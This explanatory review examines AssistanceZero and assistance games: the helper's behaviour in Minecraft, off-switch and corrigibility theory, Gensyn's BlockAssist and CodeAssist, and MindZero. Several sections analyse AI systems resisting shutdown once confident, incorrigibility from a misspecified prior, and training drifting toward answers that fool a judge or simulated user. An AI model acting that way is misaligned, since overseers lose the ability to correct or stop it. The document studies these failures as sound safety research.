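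The experiment could be repeated with existing methods, since the code and a trained assistant are public. A repeat with more players, several expert helpers, and records of building time and mental effort would fill most of the gaps. Publishing the sixteen players' action counts would be enough to show how much the number of actions fell.

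## What the assistant was seen to do: filling in, holding back and undoing mistakes

The evidence of what AssistanceZero did to help the sixteen players comes from a few videos and the players' written comments. Ratings and action counts measure only how much it helped. Laidlaw and colleagues published three clips as examples of "emergent" behaviour, meaning behaviour the assistant learned in training without anyone writing a rule for it.

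### Three clips and some comments

In the foundation clip, the player digs out the outline of the house's foundation. The assistant then starts breaking the ground blocks inside the outline, and the two finish the hole together. In the roof clip, the player begins a roof and then moves to another part of the house while the assistant finishes the roof. In the wall clip, described at the start, the player breaks one block of a wall that is too high, and the assistant helps break the others.

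Players' written comments support what the wall clip shows. Laidlaw and colleagues report that players were impressed by how well the assistant learned from corrections, for example by breaking several wrong blocks after the player had broken one or two. They don't say how many players wrote this, but the players didn't know which assistant they had, and the comments suggest that the behaviour occurred in more than one game.

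The group's website also has full recordings of two players, numbers 25 and 31, in all four conditions, played at double speed. The group mentions no failures or interference in the accompanying text, and the too-high wall is the only specific mistake it describes. This is weak evidence that such problems were rare. In simulation, every assistant made the very fast PPO partner take more actions, so an assistant could plausibly interfere with a quick human player.

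### When a block is worth placing

Whether the assistant should fill in a cell or hold back depends on the expected reward. As in the corner example, placing stone in a cell that will be either stone or air earns $2p-1$ on average, where $p$ is the probability of stone. This is negative when $p<0.5$, so the assistant does better to wait or work elsewhere, unless the player's reaction to the block would be informative enough to make up for the loss.

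With more than two possibilities, placing a block gains reward on average only if its type is more likely than all the others combined. Suppose a cell in the floor holds dirt, and the goal head gives probabilities of 0.3 each to wood, stone and glass and 0.1 to dirt. The cell will almost certainly be solid, but placing any of the three other materials would lose 0.4 points on average. Under the published reward, breaking the dirt earns a point whenever dirt is wrong, whatever belongs there instead, so it is worth $0.9-0.1=0.8$ on average. The assistant should therefore break the dirt and leave the player to start the floor.

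This fits the foundation clip. Once the player has dug the outline, the assistant only needs to know that the ground inside must be dug out too. The roof requires a riskier guess, because the assistant has to choose both a shape and a material. After the player leaves, the assistant gets little new evidence about the roof, since the blocks it places itself provide none. The player's first few rows must have made particular blocks more likely than not. The player's absence is also slight evidence that the roof is right, because someone who saw it going wrong might have come back to fix it.

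None of the clips isolates waiting. The captions for the foundation and roof clips describe the assistant as watching while the player starts, but an assistant can stand still for other reasons. The PPO assistants did so because they had learned to do almost nothing. The imitator trained to resemble GitHub Copilot also waited when it was unsure, and Macindoe's sidekick, which planned with POMCP, could wait to see which robber the human was chasing. The important test is whether the assistant starts work once the evidence is good enough, and AssistanceZero did so in both clips.

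### What one broken block changes

Suppose the assistant has added a top row of stone to a wall and assigns a probability of 0.9 that the row belongs there. Breaking one of its blocks would be worth $1-2\times0.9=-0.8$, so the assistant leaves the row alone. If the player then breaks one block and the probability for the whole row falls to 0.1, breaking each remaining block becomes worth $1-2\times0.1=0.8$, while putting the broken block back would be worth −0.8. The same reward estimate now favours removing the row, so the assistant doesn't need a separate rule about respecting corrections.

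For the belief to fall from 0.9 to 0.1, the player must be 81 times more likely to break the block if the row is wrong than if it is right, because the odds go from 9 to 1 in favour of the row to 9 to 1 against it. In the first example of a too-high wall, the two probabilities were 0.20 and 0.01, a ratio of 20, which would lower the belief only to 0.31. Breaking another block would then be worth 0.38, which is still enough for the assistant to act.

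If the ratio were only 5, the first broken block would lower the belief to 0.64, and the assistant would leave the rest of the row standing. A second broken block would lower it to 0.26, and the assistant would start breaking blocks. Players' comments about breaking "one or two" blocks are consistent with this range, although they don't show what the network believed. A correction can also fail to overturn a strong initial belief, as in the Tetris example, where one block at the side was sometimes not enough.

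The calculation treats the row as all right or all wrong. This assumption isn't built into the network, which has to learn from the training houses that the top of a wall is usually level. Its input helps by distinguishing a cell the player has just emptied from one nobody has touched. But the generalization can be wrong. If the player is making a gap for a window or building battlements, the assistant should leave the neighbouring blocks alone. If the player breaks a block just to get out of the house, the wall may be correct and the block should eventually go back.

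During training, the assistant places wrong blocks, the simulated partner breaks some of them, and the goal head learns to predict the finished house. This directly favours learning from corrections, so the behaviour is emergent only in the sense that nobody programmed it.

The assistant's "learning" is also limited to a single game. During play, the network's weights stay fixed and only its memory and its view of the world change. An assistant that has just learned the right height for one player's walls would start the next house with the same initial beliefs as before.

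Laidlaw and colleagues also describe the behaviour as "understanding pragmatic communication", which usually means working out what someone means beyond the literal content of their message. The assistant draws a conclusion about a whole row from one block, but its human model breaks blocks because they are wrong, not to send a message, so the clip doesn't show that the assistant recognizes deliberate signals.

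### Three things that deference can mean

Supporters of assistance games hope that an AI system that is uncertain about people's goals will defer to them. In the building game, deference could mean any of these:

- Waiting when unsure. The reward implies that the assistant should do this, but Laidlaw and colleagues publish no count of how often it waits or whether it waits at the right times.
- Treating a correction as evidence. The wall clip shows this happening, and the players' comments describe it.
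- Accepting being stopped. Nobody tested this in the study.

Players have no in-game action for stopping the assistant, and the assistant can't take any action to prevent being stopped. According to the instructions on PyPI, a user ends a game early by pressing Ctrl+C outside the game, which stops the program whatever the assistant believes. This works well for an experiment, but it provides no evidence about how the assistant would treat an off switch it could disable.

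### Why uncertainty gives a reason to accept being stopped

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the main argument for expecting such an assistant to leave its off switch alone. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know $U$, the value to the human of an action it is considering. It can act without asking the human, which earns $U$. It can switch itself off, which earns 0. Or it can announce the action and let the human allow it or press the off switch.

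A rational human allows the action if $U$ is positive and presses the switch if it is negative. By waiting, the robot gets the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Its gain over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta=\min\bigl\{P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0],\;P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\bigr\}.$$

The first quantity is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting immediately. Both are positive as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

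In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both the off-switch paper and the AssistanceZero paper. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves 60 per cent of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking first is worth 18 on average.

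Suppose Rob is more confident and expects a value between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth $0.9\times45=40.5$, so the advantage of asking shrinks from 8 to 0.5. If Alice's answer fails to match her true preference with probability $\varepsilon$, asking is worth $40.5-41\varepsilon$, and Rob does better to book once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2 per cent. With the original range of −40 to 60, asking is worth $18-26\varepsilon$ and booking is worth 10, so Rob would keep asking until the error rate passed about 31 per cent.

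Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general version of this trade-off. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, and $\pi'(U)$ measures how quickly this probability rises as the action gets better. $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more valuable when the robot is uncertain and the human is perceptive, and less valuable when the human often overrules the robot's best guess. A robot with no uncertainty should defer only to a perfectly rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot is sometimes right not to defer, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

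Later researchers relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a stage in which the robot estimates the human's values from preferences the human communicates. If the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

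The argument depends on the human's choice being informative. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the best of the other options. AssistanceZero treats the person as part of its environment but still has an incentive to wait, because the actions in its human model depend on the goal. When the person breaks a block, this can therefore change the assistant's estimate of the goal, which a random accident should not do.

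When the assistant places a block, the player can leave it or break it, though breaking it uses a step that could have gone towards a correct block. The assistant can't ask first, and neither it nor the player can do permanent damage, so it makes sense for the assistant to act on a moderately likely guess and undo it later if it is wrong. The off-switch argument, by contrast, is mainly about actions that people would want to stop before they happen.

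### What happens when the assistant is confident or wrong

The main objection is that the robot's reason to defer disappears as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem. In their game, the robot can learn about $U$ only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call the broader objection the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post by Scott Alexander, illustrates it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI's uncertainty about the colour gives it a reason to ask people, but no reason to let them shut it down, because it can find out the colour and then make the paperclips.

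In replies included in the post, Russell argued that the AI in the example could be certain about paperclips only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. If the prior left out people's true preferences but included a goal that was only 0.1 per cent different, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve alone. He also argued that continuing to observe is an action that people might object to, for example if the AI is using scarce resources, so an AI that isn't sure of their permission would still have a reason to ask.

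Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, answered that an AI will stop deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. The AI can foresee that moment and resist being shut down before it arrives. He also expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would settle on something far from human values. Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky's objection works if the AI's model of people can be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct, and that Russell's replies work otherwise.

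*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which a programming mistake causes this kind of error. The programmer gets the set of possible reward functions wrong, and the AI then has no incentive to follow a shutdown command. A comment on the post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives an everyday example, in which an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may take a plea for chocolate as a sign that the person can't admit to liking something so plain.

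Versions of both problems can arise in the wall example. Suppose again that a player is 20 times more likely to break a block if the row is wrong. An assistant that starts with a probability of 0.9 that the row is right will think it is probably wrong after one broken block. If it started at 0.999, it would need three, assuming each break counted as separate evidence. After the first, the probability would still be 0.98, and replacing the broken block would be worth 0.96. If it started at exactly 1, no number of broken blocks would change the probability.

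The formula that turns the outputs of AssistanceZero's goal head into probabilities never gives a block type a probability of exactly zero. This meets Russell's condition in a narrow sense, but it offers limited protection. The network makes a new prediction after each step instead of applying Bayes' rule to its earlier belief, and that prediction could stay wrong despite repeated corrections if the house or the player is unlike anything in training. Such errors should be less common with a player who follows a blueprint from the CraftAssist collection than with one who changes their mind or builds a bridge.

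Uncertainty alone is hard to rely on, because *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that agents which simply maximize expected reward over their beliefs don't accept correction in general. The proof assumes that the agent can tamper with its own reward and that some catastrophic states wrongly earn positive reward. The building game has neither feature, but AssistanceZero is also designed to maximize expected reward, so nothing in the algorithm itself rules out the failure in an environment that has both.

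There are positive results too, but their conditions are demanding. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should if four conditions hold. The agent must know what the human has observed, and it must be able to work out the human's values from its own observations and control whether it shuts down. The human must not ask for an unnecessary shutdown. Under these conditions, the agent stops because it agrees that stopping is best, but people mostly want an off switch for cases where the agent's judgement is wrong.

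Making the assistant permanently unsure would not solve the problem, because an assistant that ignores good evidence is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot in their game was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it less effective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related finding by Milli and colleagues that, when people make mistakes, an agent that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that follows every instruction.

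Carey suggests looking for systems that obey a shutdown command even if much of their software is wrong, as long as one small, verified part works. Pressing Ctrl+C to end a Minecraft session is similar, because it doesn't depend on what the assistant believes the person's goal is. It works easily here because the assistant can act only inside the game.

### What to count

A clip shows that a behaviour happened at least once, but not how often. Suppose the sixteen players each corrected AssistanceZero five times. Even if the assistant generalized correctly from only one correction in twenty, there would be a 98 per cent chance of at least one good example among the 80 corrections. The full recordings are less selective than the clips, but they cover only two of the sixteen games with AssistanceZero.

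The software saves the data from each game, so researchers who have the recordings of the experiment could count the following:

- After a player breaks a block that the assistant placed, how many similar wrong blocks does the assistant break over the next hundred steps, and how many correct ones?
- How often does the assistant put back a block that the player removed, and how often does that block belong there?
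- When the assistant waits, is there a block within reach that its goal head considers more likely right than wrong?
- How often does the player have to undo the assistant's work or walk round it?

The first count needs a comparison, because the assistant might have broken the extra blocks even without the correction. Researchers could give the released network the same recorded game twice, once with the player's correction and once with the player waiting. If the probability of stone in the rest of the row fell only in the version with the correction, the correction must have caused the change.

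Testing whether the assistant accepts being stopped would require a new version of the game, in which the player has a button that freezes the assistant and the assistant has a way to disable the button. Researchers could then compare how the assistant behaves early in a game, when many houses are still plausible, and later, when it is confident about the goal. They could repeat the test with buildings unlike those in training. They would also need recordings of when real people press such a button, since the eighteen games used to build the current human models contain no examples.

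## Attempts to use the method outside the original study

Gensyn, a company building a network that trains AI models on many people's computers, released two programs based on assistance games. BlockAssist, from 2025, is used in Minecraft, and CodeAssist is used for programming exercises. Laidlaw and colleagues also outlined how assistance games could be used in chats with a language model, and other groups have since tested parts of this idea.

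### BlockAssist

In BlockAssist, the player builds a structure shown in the game by breaking blocks marked in red and placing others where indicated. Gensyn says the assistant, like AssistanceZero, predicts rewards and the player's actions with a neural network and plans with Monte Carlo tree search. After each session, the program trains a model on the recording. According to Gensyn's *Using BlockAssist*, this training happens on the player's own computer. The program then uploads the model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and records the contribution on Gensyn's test network.

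The uploaded files suggest that the recordings train a model of the human player, although Gensyn wrote that each one trains an updated assistant. The model that Sokolova shared in *Gensyn BlockAssist* in October 2025 contains one policy, named "human". According to its file path, it is a behaviour-cloned model of a person playing with an assistant, after one training iteration. The upload by unionber, in *blockassist*, is almost exactly the same size and uses the same behaviour-cloning code, including the random swaps of block types from the original study.

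A cloned model of this kind plays the person's role and can see the blueprint, so it can't replace the assistant. A clone of one player could be a first step towards an assistant suited to that player, but someone would still have to train AssistanceZero against it, and doing so after every session would be demanding for a home computer.

Sokolova's upload describes BlockAssist as a "distributed extension" of AssistanceZero. Training is distributed in that each player's computer trains its own model. Gensyn's guide doesn't describe a step that combines the models, so it's unclear how one player's corrections would improve another player's assistant. The recordings might have been more useful than the models, because they could have shown how a variety of players react to an AI assistant's mistakes, which the original eighteen games did not.

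### CodeAssist

CodeAssist gives the user short programming problems in the style of LeetCode, a website for practising for coding interviews. Gensyn's *Introducing CodeAssist* describes a frozen language model, Qwen2.5, that writes the code and comments, and a small trainable model that decides when and how to step in. When the user stops typing, the assistant may write into the file without asking.

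The files that dongqn69 uploaded in *codeassist* include a small assistant model and a small human model, each 3.71 megabytes. Each model contains a little over 900,000 numbers, assuming four bytes per number, the usual size for the format the files use.

CodeAssist doesn't appear to keep AssistanceZero's tree search or its belief about the person's goal, since Gensyn's documents describe neither. The program trains on recorded sessions with behaviour cloning and then uses PPO, which had produced almost useless assistants in Minecraft. A second training stage has a name similar to AlphaZero's, but it also updates the model with PPO. The separate human model is the part that most clearly comes from the original design.

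The reward doesn't depend on a hidden goal either. Gensyn's *Using CodeAssist* lists rewards based on the user's reactions. Code the user leaves alone gets a positive reward, and code the user edits after a short delay gets a moderate one. Deleting the code after working around it results in a mild penalty, and deleting it immediately results in a harsh one.

CodeAssist rewards the assistant for code that stays, even if the user hasn't noticed a bug in it, such as a function that crashes when it receives an empty list. Laidlaw and colleagues criticized RLHF for this weakness. CodeAssist also runs the user's solution against test cases, but the results are not among the listed rewards.

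Gensyn warns users against deleting everything the assistant writes, even when it is wrong, because this teaches the assistant to be passive. PPO failed in the same way in Minecraft. Gensyn advises leaving a poor suggestion in place for a while before fixing it. This may keep the assistant active, but it makes the user's behaviour less reliable evidence of what the user wants. An assistant that estimates the user's goal could learn from an immediate deletion without becoming less likely to help elsewhere.

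When the small model isn't confident enough to act, it waits for the user. Users can also pause the assistant, which the Minecraft players could not do, but typing a single character starts it again. Gensyn acknowledges in *Troubleshooting* that performance may fall after the first or second training run, and that the assistant occasionally overwrites the starting function or begins solving a different problem. Gensyn tells users to expect clearer improvement after four or five sessions but gives no measurements to support this.

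Gensyn no longer maintains either program, as it announced in *BlockAssist (Paused)* and *CodeAssist (Paused)*. When it launched CodeAssist, it promised regular technical reports, but no controlled results for either program appear to have followed. The two programs show that people can install and run an assistant of this general kind at home. They add no evidence that AssistanceZero helps people, and CodeAssist would be a poor test of the algorithm even if Gensyn had measured its effects.

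### A chat as an assistance game

Laidlaw and colleagues end their paper by outlining how a language model could be trained through an assistance game. The person and the assistant take turns sending messages, which are the actions, until the person ends the chat. The state is the conversation so far. The hidden goal is a written task description drawn from a large collection. A language model prompted with the description plays the person, and might first be trained further on real chats. Another model reads the same description and judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task. In a version for programming, the goal is a set of test cases that the finished code must pass.

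They expect this to encourage clarifying questions, especially when a task is too complicated to explain in one or two messages. They also expect less deception, because an assistant that fooled the simulated person would still get a low reward from the judge, and hidden tests would give it a reason to look for bugs that the person had missed. They ran no experiments to test these expectations.

Much of the formal structure carries over to chat. With the simulated person held fixed, the chat is again a POMDP. The training program has access to the hidden task, as it did to the finished house, so it can provide labels. Predicting the next state is even easier than in Minecraft, because each message is added to the conversation. A language model that isn't given the task description could replace the human-action head by predicting what the user will write next.

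The goal head has no obvious counterpart for a request such as "help me write a fair but firm letter to my landlord." In Minecraft, the probabilities for one cell are enough to score a block, but a letter has no cells, and its parts affect each other, since a sentence that suits a firm letter may ruin a friendly one. A program could use a language model to estimate the chance that a draft would satisfy the user, but this would replace a simple sum over block types with another prediction that could be wrong.

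The building game also gives a reward after every block, while the proposed judge gives one verdict at the end, so a chat assistant would have to learn from that verdict which of its messages helped. The assistant might also ask far too many questions unless later reward counts for less or the simulated person loses patience, because otherwise extra questions wouldn't reduce its reward.

Search would take much more computation in a chat than in Minecraft. A Minecraft simulation needs only one pass through a fairly small network, while a simulated chat exchange needs a whole message from each side. If each message has 200 tokens, the pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time, then 100 simulations of a single exchange would take 40,000 generation steps for each reply. Two messages can also mean the same thing in different words, so a search that treated every wording as a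 separate action would rarely visit any of them twice, and it would need a short list of candidate replies instead. AssistanceZero did equally well in Minecraft without search during the test, so a chat assistant might need search only in training, but that would still take a lot of computation.

The judge is a weaker safeguard than the edit distance, which is never wrong about whether a block matches the blueprint. Suppose a judge accepts every completed task and 5 per cent of ordinary failures. An assistant that tries to complete the task and succeeds 40 per cent of the time gets an average reward of 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.43. If some style of answer never completes the task but the judge accepts it half the time, it gets 0.50, and training will favour it. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its reliability during training, because training would gradually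 shift the assistant towards answers the judge gets wrong. Confident wording is less likely to affect the result of hidden tests, but an assistant can pass an incomplete set with code that fails in untested cases.

### Training language models against simulated users

Researchers have since trained chat assistants with simulated users, though without AssistanceZero's search. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses a set-up close to the proposal. A simulated user and an assistant have up to five exchanges. In WildChat, a large collection of real chats, 91 per cent of conversations fall within that limit. The assistant sees only part of what the user wants, because real users often start with a vague request and reveal the rest over several messages.

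The same work treats the simulated user as a source of error in training. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, and an assistant gets little practice in coping with this if its simulated user doesn't do the same. The Minecraft assistants trained with near-perfect builders had this problem too.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports results that are relevant to the choice of judge. Its experiments trained small Qwen2.5 assistants (1.5 billion parameters) over several turns using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same prompt. The assistants received a reward after each turn. In some runs, a separate judge model with 14 billion parameters gave the reward. In others, the simulated user gave it as a score along with its reply.

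Every trained version satisfied more items on a checklist of requirements than the original assistant. Rewards from the simulated user worked better than rewards from the separate judge and took much less computation. This supports training with simulated users in general, and suggests that the separate judge in Laidlaw and colleagues' outline may not be the best source of reward. But their argument about deception depends on the judge being separate from the user. If the simulated user also gives the reward, an assistant that fools the user is rewarded for it, and a better checklist score doesn't show whether this happened.

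Another attempt, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), defines an "open-universe" assistance game, in which the assistant can't list the possible goals in advance and the goals may change during the conversation. In its grocery example, the assistant keeps an explicit probability distribution over goals written in ordinary language, and either asks a question or adds something to the cart. The reward is the number of current goals that the cart satisfies, and each goal is removed once it is met. The paper concludes that classical POMDP methods don't apply, because the possible goals are open-ended text. AssistanceZero also avoids listing complete houses, but only because every house fits the same grid.

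### MindZero

In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to guess a person's goal from their actions and update the guesses as the person worked. The trained model lists several complete goals with a probability for each, and a separate planner decides how to help. The "Zero" refers to the absence of goal labels, and the method does not use tree search.

Instead of learning from the true goal, MindZero learns from how well its guesses explain what the person did. For each guessed goal $i$, a planner or another language model estimates how likely the person's actions would be if that were the goal. Multiplying this by the goal's prior probability gives a weight $w_i$. If the model assigns probability $q_i$ to the goal, its reward is

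$$R=\sum_i q_i\log w_i-\sum_i q_i\log q_i.$$

The first term is higher when the probability is on goals that explain the actions, and the second, called entropy, is higher when the probability is spread out. For a given list of goals, the reward is highest when each $q_i$ is proportional to $w_i$, which is what Bayes' rule would give if those were the only possible goals. For example, if two goals have weights of 0.08 and 0.02, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a reward of −2.30, while putting all the probability on the first goal gives −2.53. The formula assumes that the goals differ. Two copies of the first goal, with probability 0.5 each, would give −1.83, so training needs some way to discourage duplicates.

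Zhang and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds. In the construction task, a person on a 10 × 10 grid wants to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other, which makes 28 possible pairs. MindZero lists two of these pairs at each step. The planner scores each helpful action by its value for each listed pair, weighted by the pair's probability. This is essentially CAPIR's rule, so an action's score includes no credit for revealing the goal. In the household task, the person might be setting a table or loading a dishwasher. The model lists ten goals, each specifying which objects are needed, how many, and where they should go.

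The researchers measured speed-up as the time the person needs with an idle helper, divided by the time with an active one, minus 1. The table shows the results in per cent:

| Model guessing the goal | Construction, simulated person | Household, simulated person | Household, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3 model, before training | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| The same model after MindZero training | 23.0 | 19.1 | 19.7 |
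| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0 | 17.7 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 9.4 | – |

The small models have four billion parameters, and the one used for construction can also process images. A version with eight billion parameters reached 24.5 per cent in construction, meaning the task took about 20 per cent less time.

In the construction task, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speed-up because their guesses kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up. MindZero's prompt included the fact that the simulated person always went to the nearer object first, and it required the model to list each pair in that order. The untrained models and the large ones had no such instruction, so some of MindZero's lead may come from this hint.

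In the household task, a language model with 235 billion parameters scored the small model's guesses during training. When the large model guessed the goals itself, the speed-up was only 12.3 per cent, so the small model had learned to guess better than the large one. The training helped some models less, and one with three billion parameters improved only from 2.3 to 4.3 per cent.

Removing parts of the method in the household task showed how much accounting for uncertainty mattered. The speed-up fell from 19.1 per cent to 10.3 per cent with one guess at the person's goal instead of ten, and to 5.2 per cent without the entropy term. It fell only to 17.0 per cent without a prior that gave a lower probability to implausible goals, such as putting an apple in the dishwasher.

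The twelve real participants did only household tasks, so there is no evidence yet that MindZero speeds up real people in construction. Their average speed-up of 19.7 per cent had a standard error of 6.3 points, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. The difference from Gemini-3-Flash was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), but twelve people are too few to show that the two are equally good. Nobody has compared MindZero directly with AssistanceZero. Laidlaw and colleagues counted the person's actions, while Zhang and colleagues measured time, so their main results can't be compared directly.

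Outside games, nobody can look up what a user really wanted, so training without goal labels could remove one of AssistanceZero's main obstacles there. MindZero still needs a good human model to estimate how likely a person's actions are under a given goal. If that model misjudges how people behave, MindZero will learn the wrong goals.

A list of complete goals shows which parts occur together, which separate probabilities for each cell can't do. For example, two guesses are enough to describe a row of blocks that will be either all stone or all wood. The model can also propose new goals at every step, so it doesn't run out of candidates as it would with a fixed set of samples. But a short list can't cover many possibilities. Ten guesses may be enough when the person is setting a table with some number of plates and forks, but ten complete guesses at a Minecraft house would probably all be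 wrong somewhere, although they might all have the walls in the same place.
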